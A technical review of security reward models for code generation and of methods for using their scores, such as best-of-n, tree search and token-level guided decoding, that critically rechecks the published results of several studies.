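Zhu and colleagues also use programs written for a different problem as bad examples, so the model has to take the request into account. SecCodePRM has no similar labels, so its training doesn't teach it to penalise harmless code that doesn't do what was requested.

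CodeScaler ranked the correct program above the incorrect one in 87.9% of random pairs, but these pairs came from the same generator and problem set as its training data. Its main advantage is speed. Scoring eight programs took 0.31 seconds per problem, compared with 3.20 seconds for a method that writes eight tests and runs every program on them.

SecCodePRM and CodeScaler score code without writing out any reasoning. The reward model in SecCoderX, which Wu and colleagues built to train generators, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Given a piece of code and the CWE category to look for, it describes what the code does, considers which weaknesses such code might have, checks for each one and ends with "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". Wu and colleagues first trained it on 37,000 examples with reasoning written by GPT-4.1, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct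 verdicts.

Training on the worked examples, with their written reasoning, raised the average F1 score across four detection benchmarks from 57.7 to 62.6, while training on verdicts alone lowered it to 53.8. Reinforcement learning brought the score to 67.9. Without the CWE category in the prompt, it was 64.0. Reasoning also seems to help with correctness. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, 2026) reports that, on part of a programming benchmark, a process reward model that reasons in text did 4.5% better than models that only output a score.

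This design is less suited to guiding a generator step by step. Wu and colleagues can supply a CWE category because they wrote each training task to provoke a particular weakness, but a developer's request doesn't include one. A binary verdict cannot rank two programs that both pass. Writing out an analysis for every candidate block would also be slow.

### How well the models detect flaws in complete code

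SecCodePRM's most striking result is on PrimeVul pairs. The model classifies a vulnerable function and its fixed version separately, and the pair counts as correct only if both classifications are right.

| | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called secure | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 93.66% | 0% | 6.34% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with chain of thought | 12.94% | 54.26% | 24.47% | 8.33% |
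| Qwen2.5-PRM, a general process reward model | 3.41% | 82.07% | 11.34% | 3.17% |
| Random guessing | 22.70% | 26.24% | 26.42% | 24.65% |

GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, did worse than random guessing when prompted to reason step by step. This was because the two functions in a pair are almost identical, so it usually gave both the same verdict, which was wrong for one of them. When it gave different verdicts, both were correct 61% of the time.

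Security judgement also seems to transfer less well than judgement of correctness. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that process reward models trained on mathematics do about as well on code as those trained for code. On the security pairs, however, the general-purpose Qwen model classified nearly everything as vulnerable.

GPT-4 and SecCodePRM were probably tested on different sets of functions, so their scores are not directly comparable. All four of GPT-4's percentages correspond to whole numbers of pairs if the test had 564 pairs (73 were correct, for example). SecCodePRM's percentages fit 820 pairs, of which it got 768 right. The gap between their scores is still far too large to be explained by the difference in test sets.

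SecCodePRM did much worse on four types of memory and arithmetic errors in SVEN, where its accuracy was 72% and guessing would give about 50%. The best earlier method in the comparison, LLMxCPG, reached 60%. The lead is smaller in F1, at 72 against 70, and a detector that labels everything vulnerable would score 67 on balanced data. SVEN's test set has only 83 pairs, or at most 166 functions, so the margin of error on the 72% is about seven percentage points either way.

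On PreciseBugs, SecCodePRM had an F1 score of 0.59, ahead of 0.48 for the best baseline. Its precision, the share of warnings that were right, was 0.53, and its recall, the share of vulnerable programs it found, was 0.67. How good these scores are depends on the share of test programs that were vulnerable, which Yu and colleagues report inconsistently. They say it was 50%, but they also report a precision of 0.20 for random guessing, which implies it was 20%.

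SecCodePRM flagged 67% of the vulnerable programs. If 20% of the test programs were vulnerable, it also flagged about 15% of the secure ones, which would make it a useful detector. If 50% were vulnerable, it flagged 59% of the secure ones and was barely better than chance. In that case, if Yu and colleagues took the baseline results from a test with the lower share of vulnerable programs, those results would not be comparable with SecCodePRM's.

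Program length does not seem to explain why accuracy was higher on PrimeVul than on PreciseBugs and SVEN. The PreciseBugs test programs are longer, averaging about 10,500 tokens compared with about 1,500 for the PrimeVul functions, but SVEN's functions are shorter than PrimeVul's, and Yu and colleagues found that accuracy stayed roughly stable as programs got longer within each of these datasets. Having less training data could explain the lower accuracy on SVEN, but not on PreciseBugs, which contributed the most pairs.

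SecCodePRM's training and test data come from the same four collections, so the tests show how well it handles new examples similar to those it was trained on. PrimeVul splits its data by date to reduce leakage between training and testing, but that may not be enough when several collections are used for training. PrimeVul and ReposVul both gather vulnerabilities from C and C++ projects, so the same fix could appear in the test part of one and the training part of the other. Yu and colleagues don't describe checking for such duplicates.

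Drawing training and test data from the same source cannot alone explain SecCodePRM's F1 score of 96.73 on PrimeVul. The reward model in SecCoderX also trained on PrimeVul, yet Wu and colleagues report an F1 score of only 61.96 for it there. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged 351 of the 435 vulnerable functions and 347 of the 435 fixed versions, so it could hardly tell the two apart, even with the CWE category in its prompt.

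Step-level labels may be much better for training than whole-function verdicts. If so, SecCodePRM should show a similar advantage on SVEN, but its F1 score there is 72, close to the 68.55 that Wu and colleagues report on a different selection of SVEN code. SecCodePRM also flagged none of the fixed PrimeVul functions as vulnerable, which is surprising because a function's safety often depends on code outside it. Until someone tests the model on fixes made after its training data was collected, the SVEN result is the more cautious estimate of its ability.

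### How well SecCodePRM detects flaws in unfinished code

Yu and colleagues check single-step scores against labels made by the same rules as the training labels, so a model that correctly gave the unchecked copy above a low score could be marked wrong.

On SVEN, SecCodePRM had a precision of 45.45% and a recall of 55.97%. About 58 of every 1,000 test steps are vulnerable. The model finds 32 of them, misses 26 and wrongly flags 39 secure steps, so nearly half the flaws go undetected and more than half the warnings are false. It classifies 935 steps correctly, close to the reported accuracy of 93.45%. A model that labeled every step secure would classify 942 correctly, so the high accuracy mostly reflects how rare vulnerable steps are. The detector for unfinished code by Chan and colleagues had somewhat higher precision and recall, but on different data.

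Longer programs are also more likely to trigger a false alarm. SecCodePRM wrongly flags about 4% of secure steps. If these errors were independent, a secure function of 14 steps, the average length in SVEN's test set, would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm.

For the other datasets, Yu and colleagues report only F1 and accuracy, but the counts follow from these. Let $E$ be the number of errors per 1,000 steps, that is, missed flaws plus false alarms. The number of flaws found is then

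$$\text{found} = \frac{F_1 \cdot E}{2\,(1 - F_1)}$$

| Per 1,000 steps | SVEN | PrimeVul | ReposVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable steps | 58 | 57 | 3 |
| Found | 32 | 47 | 1 |
| False alarms | 39 | 64 | 5 |
| F1 | 50.17 | 55.71 | 23.79 |
| Accuracy | 93.45% | 92.57% | 99.33% |
| Accuracy of calling every step secure | 94.2% | 94.3% | 99.7% |

F1 on ReposVul is low partly because few of its steps are vulnerable. If only 1% of steps in SVEN were vulnerable and the model's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 45% to about 12%. Everyday code is probably closer to this 1% case than to a test set in which half the functions are known to be vulnerable.

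The PrimeVul counts are hard to reconcile with the results on complete functions. Sixty-four false alarms per 1,000 steps average more than one per function, yet SecCodePRM flagged none of the fixed functions when scoring them whole. One possibility is that the false alarms were too mild to lower a function's overall score. Another is that nearly all of them fell in the vulnerable versions. In that case, the model could often distinguish vulnerable versions from fixed ones without locating the flaw, as one would expect if its training data included the function or a close copy.

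The fourth dataset, PreciseBugs, is missing from the table because its published figures cannot all be true. Yu and colleagues report an F1 score of 90.00 in their results table but 100.00 in the text. A score of 100 would mean no errors, but the accuracy is 93.94%, or about 61 errors per 1,000 steps. At that accuracy, an F1 score of 90 would require 273 flaws found per 1,000 steps, but only about 18 steps per 1,000 are vulnerable according to their description of the dataset. With that share and that accuracy, F1 could be at most 38. In the abstract and lay summary of the ICML 2026 version, Yu and colleagues repeat that SecCodePRM outperforms earlier methods but give no figures there that would correct the error. The PreciseBugs result on unfinished code is best left out of any assessment of the model.

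OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, which is larger than SecCodePRM, scored an F1 of only 22 to 26 on SVEN's steps, depending on how long it reasoned. Yu and colleagues attribute general models' low scores to a tendency to call vulnerable code safe. At its highest reasoning setting, however, GPT-oss-120B had an accuracy of 60%, so it was wrong on about 400 of every 1,000 steps. Since only about 58 of those 1,000 steps are vulnerable, at least 340 of the errors must have been false alarms. This contradicts the model's listed precision of 71% and recall of 16%, which may have been swapped. Swapping them doesn't change F1, so SecCodePRM still scores higher, but GPT-oss-120B's problem was probably too many warnings.

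SecCodePRM makes enough errors to annoy a developer who saw every warning, but it could still help a search that chooses among several candidate steps. On SVEN, 45% of the steps it flags are vulnerable, compared with 2.8% of the steps it passes. Avoiding flagged steps would cut the share of vulnerable steps from 5.8% to 2.8%, but would also reject about 4% of the secure ones. This assumes that the error rates on SVEN's test code also hold for code that a generator is still writing, and that at least one candidate is safe.

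## Turning scores into a choice of program

A reward model only produces scores. To use them to get safer code, a system needs a procedure for generating and comparing candidate programs. If the model scores every step, the system also needs a rule for comparing programs that each have several scores.

### Best-of-n and step-level search

Best-of-n compares candidates once, when they are complete:

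1. Sample $n$ complete programs from the generator.
2. Score each program.
3. Return the program with the highest score and discard the other $n-1$.

Step-level search compares them at every step:

1. Start from the request and an empty prefix.
2. Sample $K$ candidates for the next step, stopping each at its first blank line.
3. Score the prefix extended by each candidate.
4. Keep the extended prefix with the highest score and discard the other $K-1$ candidates.
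5. Go back to line 2 until the program is complete.

*Beam search* is a wider version that keeps several prefixes at each step.

With $n = K$, both methods generate about the same amount of code. Take a program with five steps of 60 tokens each, and ten candidates:

| | Best-of-10 | Step-level search, 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Scoring passes | 10 | 50 |
| Tokens the reward model reads | 3,000 | 9,000 |
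| Pauses to wait for scores | 1 | 5 |

Best-of-10 needs only ten passes because a model like SecCodePRM can score every step of a finished program in one pass. In step-level search, the reward model processes the whole prefix again with each new candidate. For $T$ steps of equal length, it processes $(T+1)/2$ times as much text as in best-of-n. That factor is 3 for five steps and 58 for the 115 steps of an average program in the PreciseBugs test set. Storing the model's intermediate results for the prefix removes this repetition. It is harder to avoid the pauses in step-level search, which has to wait for scores before starting the next step, while best-of-n can generate all its programs in parallel.

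Step-level search can combine good steps that never occurred together in one sample. Suppose a program has 14 steps, each with an independent 5.8% chance of being vulnerable. Both numbers are averages for SVEN's test functions. A single sample is then secure 43% of the time. With a perfect flaw score, best-of-4 would return a secure program 90% of the time, and step-level search with four candidates per step would do so more than 99.9% of the time.

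SecCodePRM's errors remove most of this advantage. On SVEN, 2.8% of the steps it passes are vulnerable, so a 14-step program with no flagged steps would be secure only 67% of the time, whichever method found it. Step-level search with four candidates would almost always find a program with no flagged steps, and best-of-4 would find one 83% of the time. The two methods would therefore differ in security by at most 12 percentage points, and extra candidates could not raise either above 67%.

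Real steps depend on each other, as when one step frees memory that a later step uses, and this is a particular problem for a step-level search guided by a flaw score. Such a search can also favour steps that put off the risky part of the task. For example, a candidate for the third block of the unsubscribe handler that only logs the address contains no SQL injection, so it may outrank a correct query with a placeholder. The search could accept several such blocks without getting closer to a working handler. Best-of-n is less prone to this because every candidate is a complete attempt at the task.

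### Tree search and backtracking

A tree search stores the prefixes it has tried and can continue from any of them, whereas step-level search never returns to a candidate it has discarded. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the best-known version, *Monte Carlo tree search*, into four phases. *Selection* moves down the tree to a promising prefix. *Expansion* adds one or more next steps from the generator. *Simulation* estimates how good the result is, for example by finishing the program and checking it. *Backpropagation* adds this estimate to the records of all the prefixes on the path.

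Selection has to balance steps that have done well against steps that the search has hardly tried. At a prefix $s$, the standard rule picks the step $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average result after taking that step, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the prefix, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has taken the step, and $c$ controls how much it explores. Suppose the search has visited a prefix ten times. It took one step eight times, with an average result of 0.6, and another step twice, with an average of 0.5. With $c = 0.5$, the values are 0.87 and 1.04, so the search tries the less explored step next. In the example with freed memory, repeated failures would lower the average for the `free` step until the search went back and tried something else.

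*VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) used a tree search of this kind to write programs with proofs of correctness in Dafny and Coq, two languages in which a *logical verifier* checks the proofs. The verifier takes the place of a learned reward model. After selecting a prefix, the search lets the generator extend it, line by line in Dafny or command by command in Coq, until the verifier can pass or fail it. If it fails, the search discards the extension and gives the prefix a result of −1. Otherwise, the search adds the extension to the tree with a result of +1.

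Generating a fixed number of candidates per step would waste computation at easy points and might produce too few at hard ones. VerMCTS therefore gives each prefix a "widen" option, which the search can select instead of an existing next step. The generator then writes another candidate, so the tree branches more where earlier attempts failed.

If the verifier rejects a partial program, no continuation can make it correct, so discarding the extension never loses a solution. The method relies on this. A pass means only that the verifier has found nothing wrong so far, so the +1 is an upper limit on the prefix's true value.

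Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested VerMCTS on 15 problems with a 34-billion-parameter generator. They compared methods by the share of runs that succeeded within a given number of generated tokens. This is fairer than counting programs because one run of a tree search can take much more computation than generating one program. At 5,000 tokens, VerMCTS's success rate was more than 30 percentage points higher than that of repeatedly sampling whole programs. On the Coq problems, whole-program sampling never succeeded within that limit. A tree search that finished each program before checking it came second, so part of the gain came from reusing good beginnings and part from checking unfinished code.

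A search that deleted every prefix with a low learned security score would lose good programs. Later code can repair a flaw in a prefix, as in the `strncpy` example, and the score can also be wrong, rating safe code too low or unsafe code too high.

A reliable check at the end could correct for some of these errors. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later survey, concludes that tree search works best where such a check exists, as with unit tests or numerical answers. For code with tests, it recommends trees in which each node is a complete candidate program and each branch revises it. Few coding requests come with security tests, so a search for secure code would usually have to rely on the reward model for the final check too.

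### Comparing programs with several scores

Suppose two finished programs have five steps each. The "uneven" program scores 0.9, 0.9, −0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The "even" one is mediocre throughout, with scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. The choice between them depends on the aggregation rule:

| Rule | Uneven | Even | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.30 | uneven |
| Mean | 0.56 | 0.26 | uneven |
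| Minimum | −0.80 | 0.20 | even |
| Threshold: 1 if no step is below zero, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | even |
| Average with weights $e^{-r/\tau}$, $\tau = 0.5$ | −0.60 | 0.26 | even |
| Average with weights $e^{r/\tau}$, $\tau = 0.5$ | 0.89 | 0.26 | uneven |

The better choice depends on what the scores mean. If they are flaw scores and the −0.8 is correct, the minimum fits, because the uneven program is vulnerable however good its other steps are. If they are value scores, each one is a forecast for the finished program, and the last forecast is based on the most code. The dip in the middle may only mean that the program needed a check at that point and added it in the next block. SecCodePRM's labels mostly mark the blocks that a security fix changed. These often don't include the last block, so its score alone would be a poor guide.

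False alarms also affect the minimum more than any other rule, since one wrongly low score is enough to reject a program. The mean can miss a flaw because high scores for many good blocks can offset the low score for a flawed one.

The two weighted averages use *softmax* weights. Each weight is an exponential of the step's score, divided by the sum of these exponentials so that the weights add up to one. With $e^{-r/\tau}$, low scores count more, and the average becomes the minimum when $\tau$ is very small and the mean when it is very large. With $e^{r/\tau}$, high scores count more, and a very small $\tau$ turns the average into the maximum, so a program would get the score of its safest step.

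The threshold rule produces many ties. If seven of ten programs pass, the choice among them has to depend on something else, such as the order in which the generator wrote them.

Yu and colleagues also describe favouring continuations with a higher "cumulative reward". If this is a literal sum, it would favour long programs. For example, ten steps scoring 0.2 each total 2.0, while five steps scoring 0.3 each total 1.5. A sum is less of a problem in the beam search that Chen and colleagues describe, because all the competing prefixes have the same number of steps.

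SecCodePRM calculates a step's "advantage" by subtracting the batch average from the step's score. If the average is one number for the whole batch, this doesn't change how programs rank by last step, mean, minimum or softmax average. It does change the threshold rule, which then requires every step to score above average rather than above zero.

### Two opposite formulas in SecCodePRM

In their main text, Yu and colleagues weight each step by $e^{-r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the step's score, so the risky steps count most. They introduce this weighted average for detecting vulnerabilities, then say that the search for safer code should maximise it too. But in the appendix on their generation experiments, they weight steps by $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is also the step's score, so the safe steps count most. For the uneven program with $\tau = 0.5$, the step that scored −0.8 gets 88% of the weight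 under the main text's formula and 0.8% under the appendix's.

The minus sign may simply be missing from the appendix. The abstract and lay summary of the ICML 2026 version contain no formula that would settle the question. It matters because the softmax average was the worst rule when Yu and colleagues compared several of them on SVEN's code-generation tasks. For each task, the generator wrote ten programs and each rule selected from them. The results are security rates in percent, for one, three and five selected programs:

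| Rule | SR@1 | SR@3 | SR@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71 | 69 | 72 |
| Softmax weights, then minimum | 85 | 74 | 77 |
| Last position, with minimum, threshold or mean | 85 | 79 | 80 |
| Softmax weights, then average | 62 | 74 | 72 |
| Softmax weights, then threshold | 85 | 79 | 80 |
| Best possible selection | 92 | 92 | 92 |

If the appendix formula is correct, we would expect the 62 from a rule that gives flaws almost no weight, and the experiment never tested the risk-weighted average from the main text. If the sign is a misprint, the result counts against that average. Either way, Yu and colleagues are wrong that all the alternatives substantially improved on the baseline, because the softmax average scored nine points below it at SR@1.

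The differences are also less impressive than they look, because the number of tasks was probably very small. Yu and colleagues don't state the number, but their percentages suggest it was 13. The values 62, 85 and 92 correspond to 8, 11 and 12 out of 13, and no smaller number of tasks produces all three. The results for three and five selected programs also match whole numbers out of 39 and 65, as 13 tasks would give. Only the baseline's 71 doesn't fit, perhaps because it is an average over several random selections. A multiple of 13 is possible but less likely.

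With 13 tasks, each is worth nearly eight percentage points, so the gap between 62% and 85% is three tasks. If the two rules differed on exactly three tasks, all three would favor the same rule by chance a quarter of the time. The better rules beat the baseline by about two tasks, and the lead may be smaller, since Yu and colleagues elsewhere report about 75% for random selection on SVEN.

The selection task was also fairly easy. If there were 13 tasks, the best possible SR@5 of 92 means that 12 of them had at least five secure programs among the ten candidates, so the reward model never had to find a rare secure program. The remaining task had no secure candidates. The baseline's best possible SR@5 was only 88, which suggests that it selected from a different set of programs than the other rules did.

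It is unclear whether the 85 in the row labelled "last position" belongs to the last step, the minimum or the mean. The row combines three rules whose formulas use the scores of all steps, but according to a note, the last score can be used alone, in which case the minimum and the mean would be identical.

The rule that combines softmax weights with a minimum multiplies each step's score by its weight and takes the lowest product. With $\tau = 0.5$, a program with a worse flaw can get a better result. If four steps score 0.9, the result is slightly higher when the fifth scores −1 than when it scores −0.5, because the weight shrinks faster than the score falls.

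The strangest result is that adding the threshold to the softmax average raised SR@1 from 62 to 85. Whenever any candidate passes the threshold, the one with the highest average passes too, so the threshold can change the choice only by creating a tie that another criterion breaks. Unless the difference was luck, that criterion chose better than the reward model's average did. Yu and colleagues don't describe how they broke ties.

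### The procedure described and the procedure tested

Yu and colleagues describe step-level search in their method section but used best-of-n in their generation experiments. In the step-level search, the generator produces $K$ candidates for each next step, SecCodePRM ranks them, and the search abandons paths that lead to unsafe code. The appendix describes the SVEN comparison as best-of-n with ten candidates. For CWEval, a benchmark that tests both function and security, SecCodePRM selected from 20 complete programs.

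In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the generator wrote every candidate program without feedback from SecCodePRM, although they write in their lay summary for ICML that the reward model "steers" a code-generating AI toward safer programs. The results therefore measure how well SecCodePRM chooses among finished programs. They don't show what would happen if its scores were used to choose which unfinished programs to continue, where its lower accuracy on single steps would matter more.

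The experiments also do not show whether scoring individual steps helped. Yu and colleagues compared SecCodePRM with random selection, the generator's own probabilities and a general process reward model, but not with an outcome reward model trained on the same security data, which could have ranked the same finished programs.

### Evidence from other studies

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested step-level search with a learned security score. *SoK* (2026), a review of secure code generation with its own experiments, covers inference-time methods such as security prompts and repeated self-criticism, but no search over steps. There are also few reward models to use in such a test. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026), a study of a related search method for diffusion models, identified two step-level reward models for code. Neither had all three of released weights, a declared licence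 and a demonstration that its step scores work when completing functions.

The closest experiment uses a static analyser in place of a reward model. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran the analyser Semgrep whenever the generator finished a line and the code so far was syntactically valid. In the version they call Steering, when Semgrep raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt. The generator continues from there. If the same alert recurs, the generator starts the program over, because the cause may be an early decision such as importing a particular package. The system allows at most five rollbacks per program.

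The best results came from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks selected because analysers flag typical solutions to them. Steering raised the share of programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%, and used 1.7 times as many output tokens as unguided generation. A method that repeatedly repairs finished programs with an analyser's help reached 66.2%, but used 9.8 times as many tokens as unguided generation.

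Rolling back takes less compute than step-level search because the generator writes an alternative only after an alert, instead of writing $K$ candidates at every step. A reward model could be used in the same way. On SVEN, SecCodePRM flags about 7% of steps. If a system resampled only those steps, and each new attempt had the same 7% chance of an alert, it would need about 1.08 candidates per step on average. In the simple model with independent steps, 67% of programs would then be secure, the same share as in a search with four candidates for every step.

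However, none of the strategies that Lunghi and colleagues tested beat unguided generation on all three of their benchmarks. On one benchmark, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so the strategies had few useful alerts to act on. On another, the most common alert was about a network setting that the task required, and the generators removed that setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. On RiskyPy, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but even there the benchmark's separate security check confirmed a significant gain in only two. A system that acts on SecCodePRM's alerts would face similar problems, given how often the model misjudges single steps.

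There is more evidence on correctness. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdverMCTS*, compared best-of-16 with several tree searches that each had 16 *rollouts*, here meaning rounds of search that usually end in a complete program. They used 300 problems from each of two collections of programming contests, APPS and TACO. The figures below are the percentages of problems for which the chosen program passed all the hidden tests:

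| Method | APPS, Qwen3-4B | TACO, Qwen3-4B | APPS, Qwen3-8B | TACO, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 36 | 24 | 21 | 13 |
| Tree search over reasoning steps | 43 | 31 | 31 | 22 |
| AdverMCTS | 50 | 38 | 36 | 28 |

All the tree searches in the comparison beat best-of-16 on both collections with both generators. However, equal numbers of rollouts don't mean equal computation, because a tree search also generates the steps it considers along the way.

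These searches also had a better signal than a security reward model can provide. In the tree search over reasoning steps, each branch is a step in a plan for the program. To judge a new step, the generator writes a complete program and the system runs it on up to five public tests, so it never has to score unfinished code. AdverMCTS adds a second search for inputs on which the candidate programs produce different outputs, and uses those inputs as further tests. With Qwen3-4B, these extra tests improved results about as much as moving from best-of-16 to tree search had. For security, a better check on finished programs might likewise help as much as a better search.

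Chen and colleagues used a learned process reward model to compare search methods, but only on mathematics problems. For a given amount of generated text, Monte Carlo tree search was the most accurate, followed by beam search and then best-of-n. When they limited running time instead, best-of-n was the most accurate under short limits, and tree search overtook it under longer ones. A coding assistant that suggests code while a developer types has very little time, so best-of-n may suit it better even if tree search would find better programs given more time.

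## Steering token by token

Step-level search chooses among the blocks the generator writes. If the generator rarely writes the safe version of a block, ten samples may not include it. Token-level guidance changes the generator's probabilities at every token, which can make the safe version common.

### The guided distribution

Let $P_G(z \mid p)$ be the generator's probability for the next token $z$ after the prefix $p$, and let $V_G(p+z)$ be the value of the extended prefix, the chance that the generator will finish the program securely from there. Guidance replaces $P_G$ with a new distribution $Q$. It should favour tokens with a high value but stay close to the generator, which has learned how to write working code. One objective expresses both aims:

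$$J(Q) = \sum_z Q(z)\,V_G(p+z) \;-\; \beta \sum_z Q(z) \ln\frac{Q(z)}{P_G(z \mid p)}$$

The first sum is the expected value after the next token. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when $Q$ equals $P_G$ and grows as they differ more. A larger $\beta$ penalizes departures from the generator more heavily.

To find the best $Q$, define

$$Q^*(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_G(z \mid p)\,e^{V_G(p+z)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_z P_G(z \mid p)\,e^{V_G(p+z)/\beta}$$

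Solving the first equation for the value gives $V_G(p+z) = \beta \ln\big(Z\,Q^*(z)/P_G(z \mid p)\big)$. Putting this into the objective cancels $P_G$ and leaves

$$J(Q) = \beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_z Q(z) \ln\frac{Q(z)}{Q^*(z)}$$

The remaining sum is the divergence of $Q$ from $Q^*$. It is never negative and is zero only when $Q = Q^*$, so $Q^*$ is the unique best choice. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, with $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$.

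Suppose the prefix in the unsubscribe handler ends in `WHERE email = ` and the next token can be a quotation mark, the placeholder's question mark or `NULL`. Choosing `NULL` produces a command that never matches any row, so the handler is secure but doesn't delete anyone.

| Next token | Generator | Value | Guided, β = 0.5 | Guided, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `'` | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.0004 |
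| `?` | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| `NULL` | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

For β = 0.5, the factors $e^{V/\beta}$ are 1.22, 6.05 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the generator's probabilities gives 0.73, 2.12 and 0.37. Dividing these products by their sum, 3.22, gives the fourth column.

The share of secure programs rises from 43% without guidance to 73% at β = 0.5 and 93% at β = 0.1. But if all the secure programs work except those with `NULL`, the share that are both secure and working rises from 38% to 61% at β = 0.5 and only 65% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.02, `NULL` would have a probability of about 95%, and only 4% of programs would be both secure and working. A value that also required the program to work would remove this problem, but the effect of any other error in the score would still grow as β shrinks.

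An earlier method reaches a similar formula by a different route. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, wanted a generator to produce text with some attribute, such as formality, and used Bayes' rule:

$$P(z \mid p, \text{secure}) \propto P(\text{secure} \mid p+z)\;P_G(z \mid p)$$

Here the attribute is "secure". A small classifier supplies the first factor. Like an outcome-supervised value model, it is trained on prefixes that each carry the label of the finished text. The result is the guided distribution with β = 1 and the logarithm of the classifier's predicted probability as the value. In the example, it gives the three tokens probabilities of 14%, 74% and 12%. With an exact classifier, this method produces the same distribution of programs as sampling whole programs and discarding the vulnerable ones, but without generating programs only to discard them.

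Yang and Klein tested the method on poetry and translation, among other tasks, but not on code. Guidance raised GPT-2's success rate at completing rhyming couplets in the right metre from 0% to 44%, but lowered an automatic grammar score from 0.52 to 0.44.

### The cost of scoring every candidate

The formula needs a value for every possible next token, and a vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens. Yang and Klein therefore score only the 200 that the generator ranks as most likely. A 300-token program still requires scoring 60,000 prefixes, compared with 50 in a step-level search with five steps and ten candidates per step. A small classifier can score this many prefixes, but a reward model with 7 billion parameters would make generation very slow.

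A token outside the shortlist cannot be chosen, however safe it is. The question mark in the example, at 35%, is sure to make the shortlist, but a safe function that rarely appeared in the generator's training data might not.

A scorer can also return values for all candidate tokens in one pass, as a language model does with next-token probabilities, so Mudgal and colleagues need only one scorer call per token. They also describe step-level search over fixed-length blocks of tokens, which needs less computation. It reached the same reward as best-of-n with as few as a tenth as many candidates, though in conversation and similar tasks, not programming. Their scorer remained useful with a generator it had not been trained for, so values may depend less on the generator in practice than the two-generator `strncpy` example suggests.

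SecCodePRM would be awkward to use for either version. It learned to score code at the end of a block, so a prefix that stops after one quotation mark looks unlike anything in its training data.

### Co-decoding with a small security model

A security-trained language model can provide the signal with less computation than scoring each candidate separately. In *co-decoding*, a small model of this kind, called the *expert*, runs alongside the generator and also predicts the next token. *CoSec* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024) introduced co-decoding for secure code and reported that it raised the average security ratio of six generators by 5% to 37% while maintaining functional correctness. The security ratio is the same measure as the security rate, so it does not show how many programs were both safe and working.

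CoSec and its successor, CoSec+, don't multiply probabilities as the guided distribution does. At each step the expert draws a token $z$ from its own distribution $S$, and the system accepts it if

$$\frac{P_G(z \mid p)}{S(z \mid p)} > a$$

where $a$ is a fixed threshold, usually 0.3. Otherwise the system draws a token from the generator. The expert therefore decides unless it is more than about three times as keen on its token as the generator is.

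Suppose the expert gives the quotation mark, the question mark and `NULL` probabilities of 0.10, 0.88 and 0.02. With the generator's probabilities from the table, all three tokens pass the test, so the output follows the expert, and the probability of the question mark, the safe placeholder, rises from 35% to 88%. Now suppose the generator is more likely to write the injection, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. The ratio for the question mark is 0.20/0.88, or 0.23, so the system rejects it each time the expert proposes it. It can then appear only if the generator picks it in the second draw, which happens with a probability of 0.88 × 0.20, or 18%. This is slightly lower than the 20% it would have without the expert, even though the expert correctly favors it.

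*CoGATE* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) identified the other side of this problem. When the expert gives a lower probability to the token it draws, the ratio is larger and the token passes more easily. The rule compares the expert's preference with the generator's, but uses that comparison as a measure of whether the expert is reliable.

Their extreme case is an expert that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of $N$ tokens. It then proposes a random token, which the system accepts if the generator gives it a probability above $a/N$. With 50,000 tokens and $a = 0.3$, that threshold is six in a million. If the generator puts nearly all its probability on one token, few others exceed the threshold, so the random proposal does little harm. But if 1,000 tokens exceed it, the system has a 2% chance at that step of inserting a token unrelated to security. Hu and colleagues argue that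 both models' predictions are most likely to be uncertain in unfamiliar code, where security decisions also tend to be hardest.

### CoGate's confidence gate

CoGate, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, checks the expert's confidence before using its token. If the confidence is above a threshold $\tau$, the system applies the CoSec+ rule. If not, the generator chooses alone. The researchers tried two measures of confidence:

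$$c_{\max} = \max_z S(z \mid p), \qquad c_{\text{ent}} = 1 - \frac{H(S)}{\ln N}$$

The first is the expert's highest probability for any token. The second uses the *entropy* $H(S) = -\sum_z S(z)\ln S(z)$, which is zero when the expert puts all its probability on one token and $\ln N$ when it gives all $N$ tokens equal probability. Setting $\tau$ to zero restores CoSec+, and a value close to 1 removes almost all of the expert's influence.

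The two gates behave differently at the same threshold. At $\tau = 0.6$, the first closes whenever no token has more than 60% of the probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the entropy gate closes only when the expert's distribution is as uncertain as an even choice among about 76 tokens, so it blocks near-random proposals but lets moderately uncertain ones through. Neither gate helps in the example where the expert was right and confident, because the gate opens and the ratio test still rejects the placeholder.

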